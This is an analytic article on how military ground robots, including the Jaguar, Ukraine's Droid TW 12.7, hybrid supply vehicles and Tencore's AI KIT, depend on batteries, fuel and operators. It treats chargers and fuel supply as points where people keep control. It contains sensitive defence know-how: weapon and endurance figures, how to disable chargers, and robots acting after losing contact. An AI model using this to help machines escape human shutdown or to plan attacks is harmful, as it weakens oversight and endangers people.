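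On 7 October 2023, Hamas breached the fence in around 30 places within minutes, according to PBS. The barrier had cost $1.1 billion and included remotely controlled weapons. The Middle East Institute noted that Israeli communications were partly disrupted as the attackers came through. No known public account describes what the Jaguars did that day. If their operators had lost contact with them, the robots could not have fired, because a human has to make that decision, unless the army had enabled the pre-programmed firing that Egozie described.

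The Jaguar seems to have played little part in the war that followed. A wartime Ynetnews article describes it as "tested by the IDF", whereas the Panda, an unmanned armoured bulldozer, was already working in Gaza. In November 2024, the army named its three main ground robots of the past year as the Panda, the Talon bomb-disposal robot and RONI, a small robot for tunnels and alleys (Israel Hayom, 2024). *IAI says Israeli military is using its teaming system* (Lappin) reports that IAI's promotional video from that October showed bulldozers and armoured carriers.

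Cohen (2024) wrote in *Gaza becomes Israel’s testing ground for military robots* that some of the army's earlier robot projects had been unsuccessful, and that 7 October had strengthened doubts about relying on technology alone. Cohen did not name the Jaguar among the failures. The doubts did not last long. Ahronheim (2026) reported in *IDF Accelerating Deployment of Robots across Frontlines* that the army was speeding up the deployment of ground robots on several fronts by June 2026. There is little recent evidence that Jaguars are still patrolling, but they may be, since routine border duty attracts less attention than combat.

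Four-legged robots have guarded US air bases, apparently without weapons. Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida received its first robots in March 2021, Del Valle reported for the air force. They were four Vision 60 prototypes made by Ghost Robotics, according to Shephard's *USAF supports testing of AI and robotic dogs*. Each was to patrol a set path while a security sergeant watched, according to Task & Purpose's *Robot dogs are coming to an Air Force base near you*. The robot can follow GPS waypoints or repeat a recorded route, a company representative told Snyder (2022). Dyess Air Force Base in Texas became the second base to field them.

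Published figures for the Vision 60's endurance vary widely. ASIS International's *Robot Dogs Set to Augment U.S. Air Force Base Security* gave more than seven hours per charge in 2020. AviationPros' *Hi-Tech Working 'Dogs' Make Robotic Paw Prints While Patrolling Air Force Base* later gave three hours and a range of six miles. At the robot's top speed of nearly 7 mph, six miles takes less than an hour, so the three hours must include a lot of standing or slow walking. There is no clear evidence that the robots at either base recharge themselves. If they don't, somebody has to attend to each one every few hours.

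In July 2025, the Shenzhen robot maker UBTECH announced that its humanoid Walker S2 could change its own battery in three minutes without switching off, according to EyeShenzhen's *Walker S2 swaps its own battery without powering down* (2025). China Services Info's *Humanoid robot Walker S2 launches autonomous battery swapping* (2025) explains that the robot has two batteries in a standardised compartment and uses both arms to replace them. One battery can keep the robot running while it replaces the other.

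UBTECH then signed a $37 million contract with a humanoid robot centre in Fangchenggang, a Chinese city on the border with Vietnam. The contract was for a pilot project in which robots would guide travellers, patrol, handle logistics and carry out inspections at border crossings, according to ForkLog. Reports of Walker S2 orders can make its use as a guard seem greater than it is. A separate order in the same region, worth 126 million yuan ($17.3 million), was for a data-collection and testing centre, TechNode (2025) reported. UBTECH assigned its first several hundred units to industrial work (UBTECH, 2025).

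The first robots had reached the crossing by mid-2026, according to Sözcü's *40 milyon doları ülke sınırına yatırdılar*. Some direct passengers into queues and answer questions about customs forms. Others read the codes on shipping containers and send the results to a command centre. *Chińskie granice pod kontrolą robotów humanoidalnych. Czy Walker S2 zrewolucjonizuje odprawy?* (Wojciechowska, 2026) also describes the project as a test, in which officers review the data. Neither source lists a weapon among the robots' equipment. It is unclear how well the battery exchange works in the heat, dust and humidity of a border post.

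UBTECH said in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as human workers, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. At half a person's pace, a robot running nonstop would do the work of one and a half people on eight-hour shifts. The Walker S2's successor, the Walker S3, appeared on 29 November 2026 with a battery life of eight hours, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026). That would cut battery exchanges to about three a day.

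### The charger as a point of control

With a charging station, soldiers don't have to collect the robot and change its battery by hand, as crews at the Ukrainian front do, and the robot's patrols spare them other routine work. But people still have to watch its cameras, decide whether to fire, reload the gun and maintain the station. IAI's remotely operated vehicles generally need one operator each, according to a later Ynetnews article, though the company is developing a system that would let one person supervise a group.

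People can stop the robot at its charging station even if the control link has failed, by switching off the power, locking the charger or blocking the approach to it. This works slowly because, on the assumptions used above, a fully charged Jaguar could still drive for about 34 km, or stand for 32 hours with its electronics on. Cutting the power to a battery-swapping station would take longer to stop a robot, because it could still use the charged spares unless guards locked them away.

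The station also provides less control if the robot can get energy elsewhere. If only three stations on a border have the right contacts, people can guard or disconnect all three. A robot that could use ordinary car chargers, or draw power from a mobile generator, would be much harder to cut off. A humanoid might eventually use plugs and switches designed for people, although the Walker S2's battery exchange relies on a compartment and batteries made for it.

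An enemy can exploit the same dependence by destroying the charger, which stays in one place, or by waiting near it for the robots to return. Soldiers can protect a charger fairly easily inside an air base, but near a front line it would be exposed to drones and artillery. One hit could leave every robot that relied on it without power within a day or two.

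## The Ukrainian gun robot that held a position for 45 days

In 2025, a Ukrainian unit used one armed robot, the Droid TW 12.7, to do the work of an infantry post for 45 days. Unlike the Jaguar, the Droid had no charger it could drive to and use by itself. About every two days it returned to a crew of soldiers, who recharged it, restocked its ammunition and serviced the gun.

Almost everything known about the mission comes from the soldiers who ran it. They belong to NC13, a ground-robot company in the 3rd Assault Brigade of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps. The corps published footage in December 2025, but Business Insider could not verify where or when the soldiers had filmed it (*Ukrainian troops say a 'droid' with a .50-cal machine gun held off Russian attacks*, 2025).

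### The gun, the operator and the drones overhead

The Droid is a tracked vehicle from the Ukrainian company DevDroid, with an M2 Browning heavy machine gun on a remotely controlled turret. It can hit targets up to 1 km away, drives at up to 7 km/h and has a range of 25 km, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground robot takes over trench duty, holds line for 45 days straight*. The gun has 300 rounds, and the whole system costs $26,000 to $29,000, according to JL's *Ukraine Machine Gun Mounted Robot Held Trench Position Alone For 1.5 Months* (2025).

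An operator controlled the robot by radio from a shelter about 10 km away, a corps spokesperson said in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault for six weeks*. A fibre-optic cable would have resisted jamming, but Ukrainian units seldom use one on ground robots. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology incubator, said in *Inside The Effort To Build Ukraine’s Ground Robot Arsenal* (Altman, 2026) that ground robots usually have to come back, and a cable suits a one-way trip.

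According to the spokesperson, aerial drones watched the area continuously and relayed any enemy movement in real time. Once someone had confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and fired. The spokesperson did not say who confirmed the threats. Mykola Zinkevych, NC13's commander, said that requests for the robot came from a local command and observation post, so the operator was probably acting on other people's judgement as well as the camera picture.

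A person therefore made each decision to fire, so the Droid would not count as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states in its AI-generated summary that "the AI system directly engaged enemy forces". The accounts from the unit and the corps all contradict this.

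DevDroid advertises AI navigation for the robot, but NC13 probably made little use of it. In dev.ua's *50% of our unit's fighters are former SZChshnyky*, Zinkevych described the unit as "partly autonomy haters". He was happy for AI to help aim a gun or watch a sector, but he did not want it to make its own decisions on an armed robot or drive one from point to point. He saw the robot as a replacement for a soldier's hands, which the soldier should still control.

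Other Ukrainian gun robots may be less restricted. Hrytseniuk told Altman that all the combat turrets in use have some AI, which recognises and tracks objects and recommends actions to the operator. When Altman asked whether the turrets that shoot down drones acquire a target and open fire on their own, Hrytseniuk answered "Yes" and declined to give details. The two answers are somewhat inconsistent, since an operator would not need recommendations from a turret that fires on its own. Some turrets may already fire at aerial drones without a command, but that would be different from firing at people, and there is no sign that the Droid did either.

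### One intersection or several positions?

Accounts differ on what the robot was holding. In the earliest version, which Zinkevych gave to DevDroid, it replaced an infantry team at a contested crossroads. It drove out each day to watch for Russian movement and withdrew each evening to a covered location, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*.

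By January 2026 the story had changed somewhat. Zinkevych said the robot had gone to multiple positions, each time at the command post's request, and had left its post only briefly every two days (*Business Insider's A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off Russians*). In May, the corps spokesperson again described a single "key intersection" under constant attack.

The robot may have used several firing points around one intersection, though none of these accounts describes it that way. Whether it stayed in place or drove out to fire when called affects how much the mission proves. A robot that stays at a junction for six weeks does most of what an infantry post does, while one that drives out when called is closer to mobile fire support and needs other soldiers or drones to watch the ground between calls.

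The date is uncertain too. Business Insider put the mission in December 2025, which must be wrong, because JL had already relayed the commander's story in November. The spokesperson put it in the summer. That fits better with the dev.ua interview, in which Zinkevych listed the month-and-a-half mission among the successes that came before NC13 became a separate company in August or September.

Nasha Niva's *Secret weapon* summarises the most dramatic version, published by The Telegraph, in which Russian groups tried to get through in fog, rain and snow, when aerial drones could not see them, and came under accurate fire from the robot. Snow would be strange in a Ukrainian summer, so this version may include details from later missions. If the aerial drones could not see the groups, the operator must have relied on the robot's own cameras, at least on those days.

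According to Nasha Niva's summary, nothing ever hit the robot and the Russians never realised they were fighting a machine. But Zinkevych had told DevDroid that the Russians tried several times to disable it. Both statements can be true only if the Russians attacked the position without knowing what was in it.

The core of the story is still believable. Ukrainian units are well able to operate a remotely controlled machine gun and find its targets with aerial drones, and similar missions have followed. The claim that the robot stopped every attempted breakthrough is harder to assess, because there is no known Russian account of the fighting and the unit has not published a count of the attacks.

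### Four hours of service every two days

When the Droid left its position, it drove to a crew sheltering about 4 km from the line of contact. According to Zinkevych, the crew needed about four hours to service the gun, restock the ammunition and recharge the battery. The unit later bought extra battery packs with its own money, which cut the time to two hours.

If the robot was on duty whenever it was not in service, its availability over each two-day cycle was:

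availability = (48 hours − service time) ÷ 48 hours

That gives 92% with a four-hour service and 96% with a two-hour one. Over 45 days, the crew would have serviced the robot about 22 times, taking about 88 hours in total at four hours per service, or 44 at two.

These percentages are upper limits. The service time may not include the journey. At the Droid's top speed, 4 km takes 34 minutes each way, and the robot may well have had farther to go. The earlier account, in which the robot withdrew every evening, would lower the percentages more. If the robot spent 14 hours a day at its post and the crew serviced it at night, it was at its task only 58% of the time, and the extra batteries did not change that figure.

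| How the robot spent its time | Four-hour service | Two-hour service |
|---|---|---|
| On duty except during service | 92% | 96% |
| Same, with an extra 8 km round trip to the crew | 89% | 93% |
| At its post 14 hours a day, serviced at night | 58% | 58% |

Even the 58% would be useful to an army if most Russian attempts came by day. But it is far short of an unbroken 45-day watch, and somebody had to cover the crossroads at night.

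The Droid's range also suggests that it mostly stood still. At 7 km/h, it can cover its 25 km range in about three and a half hours. The round trip to the crew used roughly a third of that range. The rest of the battery had to power the radio, cameras and turret for almost two days, along with any movement between positions.

"Battery charge is a major factor," the corps spokesperson told Washington Technology. "There is never enough of it." The spokesperson's remedies were larger batteries, or two to four batteries for each robot. The Droid seems to have lasted longer than most. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* reported in April 2026 that most ground robots last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy finds and destroys them.

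The spokesperson made the same complaint about ammunition. An M2 fires roughly 500 rounds a minute, so 300 rounds last about 36 seconds. If the robot started full and the crew refilled it at every visit, it had at most 6,900 rounds for the whole mission, or about 150 a day, enough for 18 seconds of firing. Claims that the Russians were under "constant" fire can't be literally true, although well-timed short bursts could easily have kept them back.

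A charging station like the Jaguar's would have replaced only the crew's recharging work, which fresh batteries had already shortened. During a quiet spell, a self-charging Droid might have stayed out for weeks, but in a fight it would have needed people to reload it after at most a minute of firing.

The robot depended on many more people than the service crew, including an operator, pilots for the aerial drones and the command post staff. No total has been published, so the number can't be properly compared with the infantry the robot replaced. Zinkevych puts the crew of an M2 at three or four soldiers, and according to Nasha Niva's summary, the robot replaces three to six. RAND noted that remotely operated robots don't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, but that the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. Zinkevych similarly told Liuksikov (2025), in *The Winner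 is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*, that people still have to run, maintain and upgrade the machines but can do it away from the battlefield.

These people take time to train and are hard to replace. Operators from civilian life may need six weeks of instruction. NC13 will not send a soldier to fetch a broken robot, and uses another robot to tow it back when possible. The unit therefore loses any Droid that breaks down where no other machine can reach it, even if the fault is minor.

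### What a better battery changes

Zinkevych gave Liuksikov a rough wish list for a future robot, including a 100 km range and removable batteries. The Lviv company PAWELL Battery says it can now come close to that range with a much smaller machine, the Plastun.

The Plastun most often carries supplies and is unarmed in that role. It weighs about 35 kg and can take 50 kg of cargo, or drag a wounded person on a special stretcher. Its stated range with the standard battery is 25 km, but in practice it could work only 10 to 12 km from its charging point because it had to drive back. Soldiers therefore had to put the charging point near the front and keep travelling there to look after the equipment, according to Censor.NET's *Risk-free evacuation*.

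PAWELL replaced the lithium-ion battery with a solid-state one, which works with the same electronics and stores about 60% more energy per kilogram. The new battery also weighs twice as much. The company claims four times the energy and an estimated range of 75 to 100 km. Its own figures support a little less:

1.6 (energy per kilogram) × 2 (battery weight) = 3.2 times the energy

That would extend the robot's range from 25 km to 80 km, before allowing for the extra weight. With the same reserve, it could work 32 to 38 km from its charger. The charging point could be more than 20 km farther back, out of reach of many of the weapons that threaten it now, and the robot could take a longer route through low ground instead of the shortest one.

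The extra energy can also let the robot wait away from base. With the old battery, every hour of waiting reduced the distance the robot could still drive, so units kept it at base until they needed it. The new battery could let it hide along the route for several hours and then collect a casualty. These are the makers' expectations, and there are no published results from a long period at the front.

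A better battery would let any robot run longer without help from people, including one that nobody could stop. But the Plastun would still need a person to charge it, and the longer route makes greater demands on its control link. With three times the energy, a Droid might go about six days between charges instead of two, but it would still have only 300 rounds.

### Thousands of deliveries, far fewer attacks

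Ground robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to Defence Ministry figures in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month for robot warfare* (2026). The vast majority were simple supply runs. Units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield information system, and earn points to exchange for new equipment. The totals therefore leave out failed missions, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

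Much of the growth came from more units using robots. The number of units rose from 117 to 230 by early June, according to LB.ua's *З початку року ЗСУ здійснили понад 50 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій* (2026). Dividing the monthly mission totals by those numbers gives an average of about 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May.

Olena Kryzhanivska, the defence analyst who first reported on the Droid mission, estimates that robots carry out 80% of logistics tasks on the front lines. But they handle at most 0.3% of medical evacuations, according to РБК-Украина's *Украина первой в мире вывела на фронт робота под управлением ИИ* (2026). Most wounded soldiers still leave on foot or in vehicles with a driver.

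Combat missions are a small share of the total. The figure of about 9,000 missions in March matches the ministry's count of logistics and evacuation missions, although Deccan Herald describes them as attacks by armed robots. Rozouvan reports that only a few of the more than 4,000 vehicles Tencore has delivered serve in combat roles. NC13, which specialises in attacks, had carried out just over 100 by mid-April, a source in the unit told AFP (*Ukraine launches 100 attacks with robots on front, military unit tells AFP*, The Straits Times).

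The best known of these attacks became news in April 2026, when President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry. He did not name the operation, and 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* suggested he might have meant a December operation by another brigade. The 3rd Assault Brigade then said it had made the first such capture, in the summer of 2025.

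By the brigade's account, soldiers had already been killed in two failed infantry assaults on the position. The brigade then sent four remotely controlled robots, each carrying 30 kg of explosives. The first blew up the entrance to the bunker. The second stopped there, and the Russians inside held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. Two soldiers came out and walked to the Ukrainian lines.

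After the robots took the position, Ukrainian infantry occupied it. They moved in within 15 minutes without firing a shot, Zinkevych told Liuksikov. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert, said in RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’* that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them to tanks without infantry support. The Droid's 45 days are the best evidence against that view, but this evidence is limited because of the doubts about where the robot was at night.

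Ukraine has also used gun robots in attacks. In July 2026, its 33rd Assault Regiment attacked Russian positions with aerial drones and ground robots carrying heavy machine guns, according to Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*. Soldiers from the regiment said that all the ground robots came back. In intercepted radio messages, the Russians reported machine-gun fire but apparently did not know it came from robots.

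A much larger attack seems to have failed. In early November, Russian channels published video of what they said were 28 Ukrainian robots advancing near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine. Eighteen reportedly carried pairs of anti-tank grenade launchers, two had automatic grenade launchers and eight were loaded with explosives. The Russians said they spotted the robots and stopped them with aerial drones that dropped munitions or flew into their targets. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) noted that the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November, and that the number of robots and the outcome were unverified.

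Axe (2026), in *Роботи замість піхоти*, accepted the figure of 28 and judged that the attack had apparently failed. The video does not show whether any of the robots got close enough to use its weapons. Axe expects Ukraine to try again because the robots are cheap and mass-produced. That may be right, but more robots would mean more control links to protect, and a slow column in daylight is easy for a drone pilot to spot.

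Even robots on ordinary duty tend not to last long. One Ukrainian unit described 27 missions as a "very long life" for a single machine, according to the Czech site Volný (2026). In the Lowy Institute's article, a soldier described a TerMIT that made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move. At that pace, a robot would complete 27 missions in about 45 days.

Even a moderate risk on each trip would make completing 27 missions exceptional. If a robot had a 5% chance of being lost each time, one in four would complete 27 missions. At 10%, only one in 17 would. The Droid drove back to its crew some 22 times and survived, so it either had a fairly safe route or was lucky.

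There is no known public total for Ukrainian ground robot losses. Ukrainian drone units destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026, according to the Defence Ministry figures in Фраза's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). The ministry checks these hits on video, but a disabled robot may return to service if someone can recover and repair it.

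## Hybrid army vehicles that generate and share electricity

A hybrid ground robot has a battery and an engine that recharges it. It doesn't have to return to a charging station, as the Jaguar does, or search for plants, as EATR does. Some new American designs can also supply electricity to other machines, but they run on gasoline or diesel, which somebody has to bring.

In July 2026, American Rheinmetall, the US branch of the German arms maker, announced an army contract to develop a hybrid robot for carrying supplies. According to Dnistran's *The U.S. Army's New Unmanned Ground Vehicle Is An Extended-Range EV*, the contract is part of Project Sustainment, which the army set up because drones and long-range weapons increasingly threaten its convoys. The contract runs for 18 months according to Harbinger's *American Rheinmetall Awarded U.S. Army Contract for Project Sustainment* (2026), but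 FleetOwner's *American Rheinmetall secures contract for autonomous hybrid UGVs supporting U.S. Army sustainment* (2026) reports that it runs for two years and covers four vehicles.

Harbinger, a Californian truck maker, provides the chassis. Forterra provides the self-driving software, and Primordial Labs provides an interface that turns spoken orders into commands for the vehicle. Harbinger already sells a civilian version of the chassis for delivery vans and motorhomes, and its chief executive, John Harris, described the military version as "still, fundamentally, a truck platform" in *Harbinger leaps into defense with In-Q-Tel backing* (Axios, 2026). An operator can also drive the vehicle remotely, by radio from up to 5 km away with a clear line of sight, or by satellite from any distance.

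### 48 kW from the engine, 350 kW with the battery

The vehicle is a series hybrid, which means its engine has no mechanical connection to the wheels. The engine turns a generator, the generator charges a large battery, and the battery powers the electric motor that drives the wheels. The battery can also power outside equipment and charge from an ordinary electric-car charger.

Harbinger (2026) lists 48 kW of continuous power from the engine and up to 350 kW of exported power. The engine can keep up its 48 kW for as long as it has fuel. Anything above that has to come out of the battery:

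time at full export = battery energy ÷ (350 kW − 48 kW)

Harbinger's announcement doesn't give the size of the military battery, but *Plug-In Hybrid Announced for Medium-Duty Fleets* (Harbinger, 2025) lists 140 and 175 kWh options for the civilian version. With those batteries, the vehicle could export 350 kW for 28 to 35 minutes. The generator would then need about three to three and a half hours to refill the battery, ignoring losses. A camp that needs electricity all night is therefore limited to the generator's 48 kW. Equipment that runs on household-style alternating current can draw only 15 kW, the limit of the inverter that supplies it.

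The stated range is about 105 miles (169 km) on the battery alone and over 500 miles (805 km) on the battery plus a full tank. If the battery is the same size as in the civilian version, the vehicle uses 1.3 to 1.7 kWh per mile. At that rate, the generator can sustain roughly 30 to 35 mph, and driving faster drains the battery.

The engine has to supply the electricity for at least 395 of the 500 miles of range, or 530 to 660 kWh. If the military version keeps the civilian 50-gallon tank, the engine turns about a third of the gasoline's energy into electricity, roughly twice the best rate in EATR's energy budget. A parked vehicle exporting 48 kW nonstop would still empty its tank in 11 to 14 hours.

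### The Razorback

Hypercraft, a company in Provo, Utah, makes a smaller hybrid called the Razorback. TechBuzz (2026) reported its specifications from an August company briefing that included a driving demonstration. A diesel engine charges a battery, which powers a motor at each wheel. The Razorback can carry 2,400 lb (1,090 kg) and export about 38 kW. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Hypercraft Unveils Software-Defined & Autonomous UGV for Tactical Operations* (2026), this power could supply command posts, sensors and electronic warfare equipment, or charge drones and other vehicles. The same article lists the generator's continuous output as 50 kW, so the Razorback could probably keep exporting 38 kW until it ran out of fuel.

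Hypercraft's founder, Jake Hawksworth, said that current military vehicles typically export 1 to 3 kW, too little for a radar. But the Ripsaw M3, a larger hybrid robot, already offers 10 kW, according to its maker, Textron Systems. Army slides by Roberts (2025) list a kit for military vehicles that provides 110 kW.

Hypercraft gives the vehicle's range as 280 miles (451 km) with a full load. Military Times' *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (2026) gives 500 miles. The lower figure seems more reliable, because it comes from the company's briefing and the Military Times article garbles the payload in the sentence that gives the range. The higher figure might be for an empty vehicle.

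Brian Bowers, Hypercraft's chief executive, said in Defense Advancement's *Hybrid UGV Integration Closes the Counter-UAS Persistence Gap* that the Razorback could stay in place "for weeks" in a silent watch mode. Running 1 kW of equipment for two weeks takes 336 kWh, nearly twice what the larger Harbinger truck battery holds. The Razorback could stay that long only if it drew very little power or occasionally ran its engine, which would make noise.

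Hypercraft also wants the Razorback to carry weapons against drones. As its partner Fortem described it at the briefing, the vehicle's radar detects a drone, an interceptor with a 1.8 kg warhead launches, and the interceptor's own radar guides it to the target. TechBuzz's account doesn't mention a person approving the launch, though there may be such a step. In an army exercise the same month, a pickup truck with Forterra's software drove itself while shooting down attacking drones with what Military Times calls an "automated turret". Neither account describes a machine choosing human targets.

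### Charging batteries with 38 kW

The number of batteries that the Razorback could charge in an hour depends on their size and on how much electricity the chargers waste as heat:

batteries per hour = 38 kW × (1 − share lost) ÷ energy per battery

A reasonable assumption is that charging through a cable loses 15% of the energy and wireless charging outdoors loses 30%, which leaves 32.3 and 26.6 kWh an hour for the batteries, respectively. *Optimizing Fuel-Constrained UAV-UGV Routes for Large Scale Coverage* (2023), a study of how drones and ground robots could share a mission, models a small drone with a battery of about 80 Wh and a ground robot with a 6.9 kWh battery.

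| Empty battery | Energy | Full charges per hour, 15% lost | Full charges per hour, 30% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 80 Wh | 404 | 333 |
| Standard 6T vehicle battery | 2.1 kWh | 15 | 12 |
| Modelled ground robot | 6.9 kWh | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Jaguar | 16 kWh | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Power supply is unlikely to limit drone charging. If a drone battery takes half an hour to charge by cable, it draws about 190 W, so using all 38 kW would require some 200 charging points. A Razorback with a single landing pad could charge two drones an hour, using half a percent of its exported power.

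### Drones that recharge without soldiers

Soldiers can plug in a few drones by hand, but hundreds would overwhelm them. In 2020 the Army Research Laboratory gave the University of Illinois Chicago $8 million over four years to solve this problem and to develop fuel sensors for larger drones. Mike Kweon, who managed the programme, pointed out in the U.S. Army's *Army readies charging port for autonomous drone swarms* (2020) that each small drone could fly for only about 26 minutes, so a large swarm would need a few thousand spare batteries. Kweon proposed that the drones instead fly to ground robots and charge wirelessly, with no soldier involved.

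The research that followed seems to have produced more route-planning software than chargers. The laboratory funded *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning Framework for Fuel Constrained UAV-UGV Routing Problem* (2023), and researchers from the university and the laboratory continued the work under a later army contract.

The later paper, *How to Coordinate UAVs and UGVs for Efficient Mission Planning?* (Mondal, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2025), describes software that plans how drones can visit a set of places as quickly as possible. Some of the places are off the roads, where the slower ground robots can't go. Each drone must meet a ground robot to recharge before its battery runs out. A neural network picks a drone's stops one at a time until that drone recharges, then plans for another drone. The researchers trained the network by trial and error on simulated missions, with a penalty for plans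 that failed. In its most thorough setting, the software generates 10,240 plans and keeps the fastest.

A team of four drones and two ground robots took 219 minutes on average to visit 60 places. With conventional planning methods, it took about a third longer. Extra drones helped little, since two drones with the same two ground robots needed 232 minutes. With 20 places, four drones were slower than two, at 160 minutes against 154. In the model, a ground robot can charge only one drone at a time, so the others have to wait.

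These were all computer experiments, and they assumed that every recharge worked and took a fixed time. Connecting a drone to a charger is harder in practice. *Fly, Track, Land* (2026) explains that a drone may have to land within a centimetre of the right spot, possibly on a moving vehicle, for its contacts or coils to line up. Researchers have landed drones on moving vehicles and on charging pads, but the paper lists as open problems doing this reliably without satellite navigation and with several drones sharing one vehicle.

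*Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration*, published in July 2026, describes an outdoor test in an area of 50 metres by 50 metres. A drone took off from a ground robot, visited its assigned places and flew back without a pilot, while the ground robot drove itself to each meeting point. But a person did the final landing by hand, and the team only simulated the recharge. There is no known public record of the 2020 project delivering a charger that soldiers use.

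### Sending power by laser

A robot could avoid docking if it received power as light. DARPA, the agency that funded EATR, tested sending power by laser in New Mexico in 2025. The laser shone into a small opening in a receiver, where a curved mirror spread the beam over dozens of solar cells. DARPA (2025) reported that the receiver produced more than 800 W for 30 seconds from 8.6 km away. The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, which measured the test, reported the same figures. The previous record for a comparable amount of power was 230 W over 1.7 km.

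The distance is impressive, but the amount of energy was tiny. Running at 800 W for 30 seconds yields 6.7 Wh, about a twelfth of what the small drone battery in the table holds. All the tests together transferred a little over a megajoule, enough to charge three or four such batteries.

A steady 800 W would be more useful. It could fill the drone battery in about seven minutes or cover the 500 W assumed earlier for a parked Jaguar's electronics, but driving the Jaguar at 10 km/h would take about 4 kW more. Beaming also wastes a lot of energy. At shorter distances, the receiver turned just over 20% of the laser light into electricity. At that rate, 800 W requires about 4 kW of light, and the laser uses even more electricity to produce it.

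Both ends of the test were on the ground, where the air is thickest, so sending power upward to a drone should be easier. Hills, trees and smoke can also block a beam aimed at a ground robot. In the next phase, DARPA plans to test relays, which could send a beam around such obstacles. For now, a robot powered this way would depend on people more than one with a full fuel tank, because whoever ran the laser could switch it off and leave the robot with only its battery.

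### Who brings the fuel?

When one robot can charge another, a fleet no longer needs a fixed charging station. The generator vehicle can follow the other robots forward and move away when an enemy finds it. That would help units like the Ukrainian ones that had to keep a charging point close to the front. But the vehicle is still a valuable target, and its engine can reveal its position.

A mobile charger is also harder for its own side to shut off than a fixed one. Harbinger's system lets an operator control power export remotely, but only while the link is working; otherwise, somebody would have to find the vehicle.

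Withholding fuel would eventually stop the fleet. A parked Harbinger vehicle that recharged ten 6T batteries a day, with 15% losses, and used 500 W for its own electronics would need about 37 kWh a day. With a full civilian tank and battery, it could continue for 18 to 22 days without refueling. Running at its full 48 kW, it would need new fuel within a day.

Hybrids reduce the number of fuel deliveries. According to Roberts's slides, hybrid propulsion saves 40% of fuel, which would turn five tanker trips into three, and its benefits include less danger to fuel crews. Robots might make some of the remaining trips, since Hypercraft advertises the Razorback for carrying fuel. If a Razorback used its whole payload for 300 gallons of diesel and a container, it could keep another Razorback exporting 38 kW for nearly four days, assuming that 30% of the fuel's energy becomes electricity. Someone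 would still have to fill the container and would probably have to pump out the fuel at the destination.

The army is still testing vehicles for this kind of work. In August 2026 it chose six companies, including American Rheinmetall and Forterra, to provide prototype robots that resupply infantry at the front, and it plans to try them with a unit in early 2027 (John, 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*). Some steps in the charging chain already run without people, but people still make most of the physical connections.

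| Step | Who or what does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bringing fuel to the vehicle | People, though companies offer robots for the job |
| Filling the tank | Probably people, as neither maker's announcement mentions automatic refuelling |
| Driving to the other robots | Software or a remote operator |
| Generating electricity | The vehicle, while it has fuel |
| Turning on the power export | A remote operator, on Harbinger's vehicle |
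| Connecting a ground robot | People with cables, except at a docking station |
| Landing and connecting a drone | People, or experimental systems |
| Repairing the engine, battery and chargers | People |

If people abandoned such a fleet today, the robots would probably run down their batteries while the hybrid still had fuel, because none of them could plug itself in.

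## Ground robots that keep driving when contact is lost

In 2026, two Ukrainian units fought using robots whose software could drive them without a person steering. DARPA tested similar software on vehicles that also searched for targets. There is no sign that any of these machines can recharge or refuel itself, so each can drive only until its battery or tank is empty, but nobody can call it back while it is out of contact.

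David Roberts, who runs the British arm of the robot maker ARX Robotics, said in Jawa Pos' *Robot Tempur Otonom Dikembangkan, Medan Perang Hadirkan Tantangan* (2026) that most robots in Ukraine can do some things without a person, such as following a list of coordinates after losing contact with the operator. That works only if nothing blocks the way between coordinates.

### Tencore's AI KIT

AI KIT, an add-on from Tencore, the maker of the TerMIT, combines hardware and software in a single unit. Tencore first showed it publicly in July 2026. According to LB.ua, its main purpose is to let a robot continue its mission after losing both contact with its operator and its navigation signal.

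When the kit detects that contact is lost, it switches to rules programmed before the trip. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports that, off the road, the kit looks for tracks or ruts left by other vehicles and judges whether the robot can get through. It also estimates the size and type of obstacles such as fallen trees or wrecked vehicles to decide whether the robot can pass. Another rule covers what the robot does if it can't go on, but Tencore doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it waits, turns back or tries another route. A thermal camera lets the kit work at night and in bad weather, and the company has since added support for ordinary daytime cameras.

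Looking for ruts makes sense because ground that has carried one vehicle will probably carry another. But an enemy with a limited number of mines will put them where vehicles drive, and AI KIT can't yet recognise mines reliably. Tencore's engineers are working on software that would estimate how likely an object is to be a mine and report what it finds to the operator. A robot that has lost contact would have to act on the estimate alone.

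Reports differ on how much of the system already works. UNIAN reports that a robot with AI KIT can carry on without contact, but that driving without GPS is still in development. Novynarnia's *Бійці "Ахіллеса" випробували в бою наземні роботи зі штучним інтелектом* (2026) lists driving without an operator, a link or GPS as work in progress. Perhaps the kit can handle losing the link while it still has GPS, but can't yet handle losing both. That would be a serious limitation for robots that use Starlink, because the terminal needs GPS, so a single jammer could take away both.

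The 429th Achilles Unmanned Systems Brigade used TerMITs with AI KIT on a combat mission in late August 2026. The company and the brigade withheld the news for security reasons until 2 December, when it appeared in Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) and elsewhere. Tencore described the route as 17 hours long but has not given its distance.

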